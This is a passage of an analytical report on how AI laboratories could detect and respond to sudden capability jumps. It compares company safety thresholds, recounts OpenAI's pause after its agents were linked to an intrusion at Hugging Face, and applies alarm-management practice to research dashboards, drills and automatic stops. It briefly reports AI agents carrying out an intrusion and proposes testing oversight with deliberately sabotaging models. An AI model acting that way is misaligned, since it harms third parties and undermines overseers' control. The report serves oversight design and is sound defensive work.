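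The outcome also depends on how well one input can replace another. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work takes half of researchers' time and nothing can speed it up, even instant coding can at most double their output. His colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions, and AI may take over the other work too. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, extra labor always helps, and a hundred times as much labor with the same computing power would make software progress nearly 13 times as fast.

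METR measured roughly a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which fits either view. Only larger gains would distinguish the two views, and by then a laboratory would have less time to respond. A seven-day doubling time seems very unlikely in the near future, because a new model takes weeks or months to train. It would have to come from improvements that don't require a new model, such as better scaffolds or short rounds of reinforcement learning. A 30-day doubling time is easier to imagine, and companies should plan for it even though no measurement shows it yet.

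### What recognition obliges a company to do

Recognizing a capability jump prevents harm only if someone then acts, and the three leading companies have made very different promises. OpenAI set out its thresholds in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind did so in its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026.

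| | Threshold for AI research | What the company must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Pursue goals for security, logging and alignment tests; publish risk reports with outside review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, "High" | Like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strengthen security | Leadership, with advice from a safety group |
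| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Leadership, with advice from a safety group |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up progress, or can fully automate any AI research team at comparable cost | Strengthen security and review the safety case | Internal governance bodies |

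Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a fivefold increase. OpenAI would have to halt development at its threshold and Anthropic would not, but OpenAI would probably reach its threshold much later. If the "several months" that the fivefold pace must last means three, OpenAI would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it met that test. It could act sooner under the other half of the definition if it recognized that it had a superhuman AI researcher.

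Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. That could remove much of the 182-day wait for a signal, but only if the company's leaders are willing to act on a forecast. The July revision narrowed the threshold in another way. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI makes research dramatically faster but other inputs slow down, so that overall progress stays constant. It reasons that the trend might then continue without accelerating. That fairly describes the danger it has in mind, but a company in that position could depend heavily on AI research without triggering any new duty.

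Crossing the threshold would not by itself require Anthropic to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Executives argued that stopping alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, the delay would last until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, the delay would last until it matches them. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" pausing.

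Anthropic's main commitment at the threshold is to pursue the goals in its safety roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these as public goals, and Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Some of the goals may take longer than the response window. Anthropic writes in the roadmap that powerful AI may arrive within one to two years, and that it doubts isolated computer networks are feasible in that time. If the response takes years to prepare, recognizing the jump a few weeks earlier will make little difference.

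In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz doubts that companies will follow their own thresholds literally. He expects a laboratory to rewrite a threshold if it crosses it in a seemingly harmless way. If a laboratory builds an obviously dangerous model that falls just below a threshold, he expects it to act as if the model had crossed it. Anthropic revised its research threshold one week before the assessment date in its August report. The revision probably didn't affect that assessment, because Anthropic's overall pace had risen. Still, staff are less likely to escalate promptly if they expect the threshold's definition to change.

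For now, front-line staff have clearer authority to respond to model misconduct than to a jump in capability. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts covers dangerous actions by its models. A researcher who sees an implausibly good score has no such rule and has to persuade senior people to act, though they may welcome the result.

### A rule that pauses earlier

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note, proposes a stricter rule. It sets the danger threshold at three times the 2020 to 2023 pace of software progress. A laboratory would measure its pace every two months and pause if it reached twice the 2020 to 2023 pace, unless it already had strong protections, such as security that can keep out a well-resourced state.

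The doubling counts once the laboratory has made three years' worth of progress in 18 months. The long period prevents a lucky month from triggering a pause, but it makes the rule slow. If the pace tripled overnight, the 18-month total would reach three years' worth only after nine months. Forethought allows a faster version, one year's worth in six months, when AI is very likely the cause. That version would react after three months, plus up to two more months of waiting for the next measurement.

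Forethought acknowledges that these signs would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so it adds a test of capability. A laboratory might give a model ten research tasks and treat fewer than five successes as evidence that the model could not greatly speed up research. Such a test can show a sudden change within days because it doesn't require progress to accumulate first. Keeping the tasks hard enough is difficult, as Anthropic found when Mythos Preview saturated the company's comparable suite.

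### When outsiders find out

Governments and the public depend mostly on what companies publish. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and each one may be up to 30 days out of date when it is published. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, a lag of the full 30 days. At the current doubling time, the frontier advances by about 21% in a month.

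A change that happens just after one report's coverage date could therefore go unreported for about seven months, until the next report. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. This shortens the wait considerably, but the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, after most of the latency in the table has passed.

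Outside review adds more time. Anthropic must send a report to an outside reviewer if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. METR's review of the August report appeared 113 days after the coverage date. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so this delay did no obvious harm.

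Clymer and colleagues recommend that companies rapidly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only staff use. They add that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly. Without such powers, an earlier report would not let officials intervene sooner.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI has shown that a company can slow down on its own. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Some of the work had already resumed, so the pause must have begun by about August 4, at most 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

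OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause: the intrusion and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. The intrusion probably came first, since OpenAI moved its work on Astra to more secure environments on August 7. The pause was therefore mainly a response to bad conduct and secondarily to a possible capability jump, not to a measured increase in the speed of research.

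During the pause, OpenAI hardened its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses, and moved staff to security and alignment. On August 26, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

Recognition took 69 of the roughly 84 days between the agents' first message and the pause, and the decision to pause was quick by comparison. By August 4, the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for three weeks, so the pause came too late to stop it, though it could reduce the risk of another incident.

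OpenAI may have had to stop again within weeks. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest written by AI models, summarizes a report in The Verge about a wider halt, which began on September 20 and covered all training, evaluation and tool use on the company's top models. If the summary is accurate, the two-week pause in August had not solved the problem.

The August pause is also evidence against the claim that no company can stop alone. OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic at the time, and some of its investors were disappointed. But the pause lasted only two weeks, in which the time horizon grows by about 9% at the current pace. A company waiting for a new security system or a better understanding of its models might need to stop for months, which none of the three has yet done.

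## Designing and testing alerts for an AI research dashboard

OpenAI's leaders could decide on a pause because the evidence had already reached them. To get such evidence to leaders sooner, a laboratory needs alerts that state what the person on duty should do first and whom to inform. Process plants have standards for designing alarms this way. ISA published ISA-18.2 in 2009, updated it in 2016 and has begun a third revision. The International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it as IEC 62682, and IEC (2022) issued the second edition that December. EEMUA's Publication 191 also covers alarm design, but ABB's *Alarm Management – A Practical Guide* (2021) notes that it is guidance with no mandatory requirements, so a plant cannot claim to comply with it.

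### Philosophy, rationalization and priorities

An alarm philosophy is a document that defines what counts as an alarm, how to set priorities and who is responsible for the system. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, plants without a clear one end up with inconsistent names and priorities, and with separate alarms of similar priority for a fault and its effects. At the Mina Abdullah refinery in Kuwait, contractors supplied alarm lists in different formats, and the lists did not match the control system's settings. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues describe how the company merged the lists into one master database, with 30 to 35 entries per alarm, so that staff could review some 200,000 alarm points. An AI laboratory where every team builds its own charts could easily end up with similar inconsistencies.

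During alarm rationalization, a team checks that each alarm signals something abnormal that needs a timely response. A pump stopping on schedule does not need an alarm, and neither would a benchmark run finishing. For each alarm they keep, the team records the likely cause, the consequence, the corrective action and the time allowed. This removes alarms that nobody can act on and gives the operator instructions that experienced colleagues wrote calmly in advance.

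The work is manageable. ISA reports that the Texas plant with the disabled alarm horn, owned by the chemical company Solvay, rationalized about 9,000 alarms in six months. The team met twice a month for at most 5.5 hours each time, or at most 66 hours in all, so it must have dealt with many similar alarms in groups. Most settings may need correcting. ISA's *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* describes a plan for three sites in which half the alarms were expected to be added or removed and 80% were expected to need a new priority or setpoint. A laboratory that spent 15 minutes carefully reviewing each metric could cover 200 metrics in 50 hours.

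Priorities keep an urgent alarm from getting lost among minor ones. They are based on how serious the consequence is and how much time is available, and the standards recommend roughly 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. These proportions apply to the alarms that sound, as exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* explains, because some alarms go off far more often than others. Plants tend to overuse the top level. In a university study, Hills found that engineers assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standard allows, and most of Solvay's alarms had been critical by default. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes a study in which operators performed better with lists sorted by priority when alarms came quickly, although operators like to see alarms in order of arrival.

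### Setpoints, deadbands and delays

The setpoint is the value at which an alarm sounds. HSE advises engineers to choose one that leaves the operator enough time to respond, but this can mean more false alarms, as with the overflowing tank. Even a false-positive rate that looks low can produce many of them. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) gives the example of a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

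A deadband stops an alarm from switching on and off when a reading hovers around the setpoint. In *OperAItor*'s simulated plant, a high alarm with setpoint L and deadband h sounds when the reading reaches L and clears only when it falls below L − h. If a capability index has a setpoint of 160 and successive readings of 160.5, 159.5, 160.2, 159 and 160.1, staff get three alerts without a deadband and one with a two-point deadband. exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* lists EEMUA's starting values, which range from 1% for temperature to 5% for flow, and recommends adjusting them to the signal.

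With a delay, the alarm sounds only if the reading stays beyond the setpoint for some time. For example, a motor briefly draws a large current when it starts. OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* shows how a short delay prevents an alarm during this surge but still allows one if the surge lasts. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites intensive care data in which a 14-second delay cut false alarms by half and a 19-second delay cut alarms by two thirds.

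*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes a rule that delays an alarm until several consecutive readings exceed the threshold. This suits the pretraining loss, which the training program updates every few seconds, but not weekly tests, where a second reading takes another week. Staff can get much of the same benefit by rerunning the test immediately. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of a false alert and a 91% chance of catching a step of three standard deviations. If an alert requires two high results and the runs' errors are independent, the false-alert rate falls to 0.25% and the chance of catching the step falls to 83%. A single run with a threshold strict enough to match that false-alert rate would catch only 58% of such steps. As with averaging, a rerun doesn't remove errors that the runs share.

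### Suppression, change control and audit

When one fault sets off several alarms, engineers can suppress the ones that follow from it. Solvay's pumps used to trigger a low-pressure alarm when turned off, so the plant made that alarm depend on whether the pump was running. Alford et al. (2019), in *Applying Alarm Management*, distinguish alarms with such added logic from basic ones, which have only a setpoint, delays and a deadband. When a grader fails, an AI dashboard could suppress all the score alerts that depend on it and show a single alert about the grader. But a capability jump might happen while the grader is broken, so the software should log the suppressed alerts and recheck those scores once the grader works again.

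Change control prevents people from quietly weakening the system. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes alarm settings that differ between operators as a sign that a plant lacks it. Uncontrolled changes to equipment can be worse. The flare drum that overfilled at Milford Haven once had an automatic pump to empty it quickly. Marsh's *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (2020) reports that the refinery had converted this to a slow recycling system years earlier to save hydrocarbons, and lists poor management of that change among the root causes. A researcher who raises an alert limit after two annoying false alerts also gives up some protection for convenience. A second person should approve the new limit, with a recorded reason and a date on which the old one returns.

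Audits catch alarms that have become useless since the last review. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the few that sound most often, and testing a proposed change on the alarms of the past month or year. A laboratory that keeps its old scores can easily test a new alert limit before adopting it, by replaying the scores leading up to an earlier capability jump and checking which day the alert would have come.

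### What rationalization has achieved

Several plants and hospitals have published alarm counts from before and after such a review. The plant figures come from companies describing their own projects. Besides Solvay and the Kuwaiti refinery, the plants include Irving Oil, covered in Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery*, and an Egyptian gas plant that ABB advised. Medical Xpress (2014) reports on a cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center, and *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* covers an intensive care unit for transplant and cardiac patients.

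| Site | Before | After | Effect on response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvay, Texas | 3 to 4 pages of standing alarms | 10 to 12 standing alarms; load down 84% | Operators notice failures sooner; no figures |
| Irving Oil | Not given | Daily alarms down 45% | Faster response; no figures |
| Mina Abdullah, Kuwait | Over 450 an hour per operator | More than 30 times fewer | None given |
| Gas plant, Egypt | 400 in ten minutes | 8 in ten minutes | Shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year |
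| Boston cardiology unit | 87,823 a week | 9,967 a week | Nurses felt it could make patients safer |
| Transplant and cardiac unit | 64,500 | 49,319 | Not enough to improve alarm fatigue |

Besides removing alarms, the Boston unit raised some warnings to the highest level, which requires immediate action. These warnings often came before a dangerous heart rhythm. The unit also let nurses adjust the alarm limits for each patient.

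The fall in counts is hardly surprising, since deleting alarms reduces the count by definition. None of these sites had a comparison group, and sites tend to start such projects when their alarm problems are worst. The Kuwaiti refinery counted its alarms just after commissioning 33 new units, so some of the decline might have come anyway as staff fixed faulty instruments. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* has a similar problem. After nurses received a manual, false alarms fell from 552 to 255, but true alarms rose from 141 to 262. True alarms reflect patients' condition, which a manual should not worsen, so the two periods probably differed in other ways.

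A more important test of an alert design is whether it helps people respond better. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000) reports a controlled experiment in which six two-person crews of nuclear operators handled simulated disturbances with eight alarm designs. The designs differed in their displays and in how much they reduced the number of alarms, but these differences had few significant effects. All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and they changed how they gathered information to make up for a weaker design. The sample was small and all the designs were fairly good, so the experiment cannot show whether replacing a terrible system with a decent one would help.

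Hospital results are mixed. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two Israeli units that let nurses set alarm limits themselves. The share of alarms that got any response rose from 65% to 69% in one unit and stayed at 50% in the other, though most nurses felt more confident. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, the share of nurses who reported having seen an urgent alarm go unanswered fell from 44% to 25%, but the median time they reported spending on unnecessary alarms stayed at 20 minutes per patient per shift. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, response times improved among nurses who used a reminder tool. That study had a control group, but this improvement comes from comparing the same nurses before and after.

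Two reviews from 2026 also give reason for caution. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found that studies rarely measured patient outcomes. In one study, the number of alarms rose after staff tailored the limits to each patient. They also cite a meta-analysis in which alarm management reduced how often alarms sounded only slightly overall, far less than published success stories suggest. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, could not establish that improvements last or that combining several measures works better than using one.

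There is good evidence that a determined team can cut its alarms drastically, but only weak evidence that people then respond faster. Rationalization is still worth doing in an AI laboratory, because it takes only 50 hours and makes staff agree on actions in advance. But the laboratory should measure its own response times rather than assume they have improved.

### Five alerts for AI research

The following table applies the method to an AI laboratory that tests its checkpoints weekly. The limits and times are illustrative.

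| | Checkpoint above its forecast range | Loss below its extrapolated curve | Steeper capability index | Saturated test | Monitor that has stopped reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score above the upper limit of the written forecast | Loss on unseen text below the forecast range for three checks in a row | Slope above forecast by three standard errors | Best score above 90% | No reading for twice the usual interval |
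| Likely causes | Real jump; cheating; faulty grader; new scaffold; leaked answers | Better method or data; test text leaked into training; logging error | More work by AI; more computing power; new training method; choice of benchmarks | Better models; leaked answers | Crashed program; broken data feed |
| Consequence | People and agents use a model that is too strong for its safeguards | The finished model is stronger than planned | Safeguards arrive too late | The test cannot show the next jump | Other alerts cannot sound |
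| Required action | Hold wider release; rerun with another grader; read transcripts | Look for a leak; test a checkpoint early | Refit without the newest model; bring safeguards forward | Replace the test; mark its chart as saturated | Restart it; run the missed tests |
| Time allowed | 1 hour to hold, 2 working days to diagnose | 2 working days | 2 weeks | 1 month | 1 working day |
| Owner | Evaluation lead on duty | Pretraining lead | Risk officer | Evaluation team | On-call engineer |
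| Priority | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low, but high if a new checkpoint is waiting |

The steeper index may be the most serious event in the table, but it gets only medium priority because the signal took months to emerge and another two weeks' delay changes little. Staff hold a checkpoint that is above its forecast before they diagnose the cause, because ruling out the other explanations takes about 16 hours of work and the hold keeps the model away from thousands of agents in the meantime.

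An alert about a saturated test would stay on the screen for weeks, because the test remains saturated, and people would learn to ignore it. Once someone has acknowledged the alert, the software should turn it into an ordinary task with a deadline. A stopped monitor needs its own alert because a chart without alerts looks the same whether nothing has changed or nothing is being measured. That alert does not cover a monitor that keeps reporting wrong values, like the valve signal at Milford Haven, which only a test with a known answer can expose.

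Stopped monitors and saturated tests would probably trigger most alerts. If a laboratory had 48 of these low-priority alerts in a year, the standards' proportions would allow about nine medium-priority alerts and three high-priority ones.

### A forecast written before the run

The first alert in the table depends on a forecast, which the team should write down before training starts. Suppose the capability index rises by one point a month, the last model scored 150, and the new run will take four months. The team forecasts a final score of 154. Its past forecast errors had a standard deviation of two points, so a limit of three standard deviations above the forecast puts the trigger at 160.

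The team also forecasts scores for the unfinished model:

| Share of training completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast score | 138 | 147 | 151 | 154 |
| Trigger | 144 | 153 | 157 | 160 |

A score of 154 at the halfway checkpoint sets off the alert. Without a forecast for that checkpoint, the score would look unremarkable, since it is only four points above the last model's and is what everyone expects from the finished model. The table assumes that forecasts are equally accurate at every stage. Early forecasts are probably less accurate and need wider limits until the team has a record of its forecasting errors.

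After a high score, people can easily convince themselves that they expected it, especially if they were hoping for it. A written forecast also makes this harder, so it should include a date, a name and the reasons behind it, and any revision should go through change control.

Teams can weaken this alert by making the range too wide. To discourage that, the laboratory can ask for a range that should contain 80% of results and check how often it does. About four of the last 20 results should have fallen outside, so if none did, the ranges are too wide. A short record causes too many false alerts. If the scatter is estimated from only nine past forecasts, a limit of three standard deviations gives a false alert about once in 130 readings instead of once in 741.

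The alert also won't go off if a team trains a much larger model and correctly predicts a ten-point jump, even if the new model is dangerous. The laboratory therefore needs a second, fixed trigger at the highest score for which it has judged its current safeguards adequate.

### One alert for many metrics

Setting a separate limit on every chart causes either false alarms or misses. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) tested a monitor that checked 20 connections in a simulated network over 151 overlapping periods. Even with a fairly strict limit on each check, the monitor raised a false alarm in 90% of the runs where nothing changed. Stricter rules reduced that rate to 10%, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes.

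Grouping related metrics makes this trade-off less severe. Staff can express each score as a distance from its forecast in standard deviations and average these distances over, say, 20 coding tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, the average of n tests has a standard deviation of

√[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n].

For 20 tests with a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the group average is 0.49 times that of a single test. If a new checkpoint beats its forecast by 1.5 standard deviations on every test, the group average is 1.5 / 0.49, or about 3.1 standard deviations, above forecast and triggers an alert. On separate charts with limits of three standard deviations, each test would have only a 7% chance of triggering one.

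Teams have to estimate the correlation between tests from past data. A team that wrongly treated the 20 tests as independent would use a standard deviation of 0.22, set the limit far too low and get a false alert from about one reading in 12. With the right limit, a dashboard that combined its 200 daily metrics into eight groups would produce about four false alerts a year, compared with 99 if each metric had its own chart. It would also report a broad jump as one event instead of 30.

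However, averaging hides a jump in a single skill. A rise of four standard deviations on one of the 20 tests raises the group average by only 0.4 of that average's own standard deviation. The few skills that could cause serious harm by themselves, such as hacking, should keep separate alert limits.

### When the cause is unknown

Alarm rationalization may work only for familiar faults. Engineers know what happens when a pump fails, and they have instructions ready. But a capability jump may be new, with causes and consequences that no review could have listed. According to Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, the marks of a good alarm in EEMUA's guide include identifying the problem and indicating what to do. An alert can hardly identify a problem that nobody has seen before.

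An alert can indicate what to do even when the cause is unknown. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so that operators could restore cooling to the reactor core before they knew what had gone wrong. A laboratory can likewise have a general alert for results that fall outside the forecast for unknown reasons, with a default response that suits almost any cause. The evaluation lead would withhold the checkpoint from any more users and agents, preserve the logs and tell the risk officer. After two working days, the risk officer would have to release the model, extend the hold or escalate, and give reasons in writing.

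False alerts mostly cause delay. If the laboratory tests 100 checkpoints a year and reads eight group scores for each, it takes 800 readings. At one false alert per 130 readings, it would have about six false alerts a year. At 16 hours of checking per alert, these would take about 100 hours of work and delay six harmless checkpoints by two days each. With one real jump a year, one alert in seven would be genuine. That burden seems small compared with the risk of handing an untested model to thousands of agents.

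The main difficulty is likely to be pressure to skip the hold. Six times out of seven, the researchers who say that nothing is wrong will be right, and they will have lost two days of work with their best model. Making the hold the default helps because nobody has to argue for it first, but senior staff would have to defend it after several false alerts in a row. The alert also covers only what the laboratory measures and forecasts, so if a model acquires a skill that none of the tests require, all the scores may stay within their ranges.

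### Planted signals

When alerts are rare, staff get little practice, and the laboratory learns little about how well they respond. Airports have the same problem with bombs in luggage. Their X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Screeners get feedback both when they find the item and when they fail to report it in time, and the airport can measure their detection rate during ordinary work.

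In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether this rate could be used to judge individual screeners. They recommended pooling a lot of data and using a large, representative library of images, because some items are much harder to see than others, depending on the angle and what else is in the bag. With enough data, researchers can also use the method to learn when screeners miss items. In 2016, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analyzed four months of results from an Australian airport and found that detection got worse after about ten minutes at the screen when bags arrived quickly.

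A good detection rate for projected images does not prove that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015, undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although American screeners had worked with projected threats for years. Those tests also covered body scans and searches, which projected images do not train screeners for. A laboratory that plants only high scores on a dashboard would learn whether people notice them, but not whether anyone would diagnose the cause or hold the model.

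Planted signals may improve detection as well as measure it, though the visual search and breast screening experiments suggest only a modest benefit. But if a laboratory plants a jump every month and a real one happens once a year, 12 of 13 jumps are drills, and a researcher who sees one will reasonably assume it is a drill. Staff therefore need a firm rule to treat every alert as real until the person running the drill ends it.

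### Measuring errors that reach the dashboard

Chan and colleagues propose a related measurement for everyday work. A company would randomly sample what AI produces, including code, analyses of experiments and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each output, it would record what review it received, any defects, their severity and when somebody found them. The company would then report the share of defective outputs and the time until discovery. Monitoring logs are the most relevant to capability jumps, because an error in one could hide a jump.

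The measurement leaves out defects that nobody has found. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on later checks, which may catch human errors better than AI errors. Planting defects can help estimate how many genuine ones were missed. If staff find 14 of 20 planted defects, or 70%, and also find seven genuine ones, the total number of genuine defects is probably about 7 / 0.7 = 10. This works only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the genuine ones, and people who invent defects tend to make them too easy to find.

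Chan and colleagues also suggest instructing an AI to sabotage research in a closed test environment and recording how often the company's oversight catches the sabotage. They caution that a test environment is less realistic than normal work and may change how the model behaves. They expect records of defects to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. Companies may also hesitate to publish these records, since they could reveal poor oversight.

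### A drill that measures latency

Simulator drills are the easiest to repeat. A team could replay the charts from an old training run, with the results arriving in their original order, and work through several cases in an afternoon. But people who know they are in a drill are already looking for a problem, so a drill measures how fast they diagnose it rather than how fast they notice it. The cases should also be hard, because in the experiment by O'Hara and colleagues the effects of alarm design appeared mainly in combination with scenario complexity.

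To measure the whole chain, the laboratory has to plant a jump in normal work. The person running the drill can do this by submitting a finished model that the laboratory has already tested and cleared for the weekly tests, in place of an early checkpoint of the new model. In the forecast above, the old model's score of 150 would be 12 points higher than expected at the first quarter of training. A rerun would expose invented scores, but with a swapped model the transcripts and reruns would all match the score, as they would after a real jump.

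The person running the drill then records when

1. the result appears,
2. someone first acknowledges it,
3. someone writes down the correct diagnosis,
4. a person with the authority to act hears of it, and
5. that person orders a hold.

The order applies only to the stand-in, so training continues. In this drill, the correct diagnosis is that the model is stronger than forecast and that the test and grader are working properly. Some drills should instead plant a faulty grader or leaked answers, so that staff don't learn to call everything a jump. Someone also has to test the real checkpoint on the same day, because a drill that hid a real capability jump would be worse than no drill.

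One drill tells the laboratory very little, since latencies vary widely. Suppose about two thirds of them lie within a factor of 2.7 of the typical (median) latency, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 for their natural logarithms. The 95% range for the median then extends above and below the estimate by a factor of

e^(t × s / √n),

where n is the number of drills, s is the standard deviation of the logarithms and t is a statistical multiplier that shrinks toward 1.96 as n grows.

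| Number of drills | 4 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, as a factor | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Range, if the estimate is 4 days | 0.8 to 20 days | 1.7 to 9 days | 2 to 8 days | 2.7 to 6 days |

About 11 drills are enough for a rough estimate, but at one a month they take almost a year, and the staff, tests and models will all have changed by then. A drill that measures only whether people notice a result takes much less effort, because the person running it can end it as soon as someone acknowledges the result. A laboratory could run this shorter drill every week and the full version once a month.

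A laboratory would need about 33 drills with its old alert design and 33 with a new one to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new design has halved the latency. It would need 29 drills in a row without a miss to show with 95% confidence that staff miss a given deadline less than 10% of the time. Few laboratories will have the patience to run that many drills, but even six are informative. There is a 97% chance that the true median lies between the fastest and slowest of the six results. If all six took longer than three days, the laboratory has strong reason to think that its staff would usually be too late to stop an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

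## Automated monitors and automatic stops

If drills show that staff would usually respond too late, a laboratory can have a program stop the process and let people find the cause afterwards. Process plants have long done this for hazards that develop faster than an operator can respond. Their automatic stops, called trips, close a valve or shut off a pump as soon as a reading crosses a limit.

### How plants divide the work between people and trips

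Engineers use layer of protection analysis to work out whether a plant needs an automatic stop, called a trip. They estimate how often something will start to go wrong and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard, or layer, fails. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which British regulators and companies wrote after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets three conditions for counting a safeguard as a layer. The safeguard must be able to prevent the accident on its own and share no parts with another layer or with whatever went wrong, and staff must be able to test it.

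Suppose the gauge on a fuel tank fails dangerously once in 10 years. If an operator misses one alarm in 10 and the automatic shutoff fails one time in 100, the tank should overflow about once in 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 years. But if the alarm reads from the same gauge, it won't sound when the gauge fails, and the interval drops to 1,000 years. If the shutoff is also out of order, the interval drops to 10 years.

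At Buncefield, both safeguards failed. The gauge stuck, so the alarms that relied on it never sounded. A separate switch should have stopped the filling, but it needed a padlock to hold a lever in its working position. The supplier had not told the installer or the site operator that the padlock was needed, so nobody fitted it (Brazier, 2011, *Buncefield why did it happen*).

The one-in-ten figure for the operator is the lowest failure rate engineers may normally claim, not a measured error rate. Under BS EN 61511, the British edition of the international standard for automatic safety systems, engineers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system. To claim more, they have to assess the whole alarm function, including the operator, as strictly as an automatic trip. Even then, under the fuel storage guidance, they cannot claim a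 failure rate below one in 100 for anything that depends on a person's response. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether even the tenfold reduction is justified, given how long the operator needs to decide and act.

The guidance sets no minimum response time. Engineers compare the longest time an operator might need, including one who has never seen the alarm, with the time until the process passes the point of no return. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a trade page, gives 10 to 15 minutes as the typical minimum for actions from the control room. That is consistent with the nuclear handbook's diagnosis curve, which puts the chance that operators still have no correct diagnosis after ten minutes at 10%. If a hazard develops in two minutes, engineers can't count the operator's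 response as protection, and the plant needs an automatic shutdown.

People still have one advantage over a simple automatic trip because they can recognize a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, as the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) points out.

### Nuisance trips and bypassed trips

A needless trip interrupts production, and restarting a plant carries its own risks. After several needless trips, staff are tempted to bypass the trip system, much as the drillers at the Pryor Trust well switched off their alarms. A very sensitive trip system can therefore give a plant less protection than a slightly less sensitive one that staff keep switched on.

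One remedy is to let several sensors vote. The figures in this table assume that each sensor misses 10% of real hazards, trips on 5% of harmless readings, and makes its errors independently of the others:

| Rule for stopping | Hazards missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two sensors | 1% | 9.8% |
| Both of two sensors | 19% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three sensors | 2.8% | 0.7% |

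The two-of-three rule is better than a single sensor on both counts, so plants often pay for the extra equipment. A laboratory could apply the rule to three monitors or graders, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

Plants also test their trips, because a trip may go unused for years and a fault could stay hidden until a real hazard occurs. If hidden faults develop at a rate of λ a year and staff test every T years, the chance that the trip fails when needed is about λT/2. At one fault every ten years, that is 5% with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly ones. An AI laboratory can test much more often, for example by giving its monitor a known bad transcript every day. It should also put every bypass through change control.

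### What AI laboratories have built

AI laboratories already have several kinds of automatic stop. The narrowest kind blocks a single action, as Anthropic's screening does. In July 2026, OpenAI described a broader kind, in which a monitor reads a model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the monitor was wrong.

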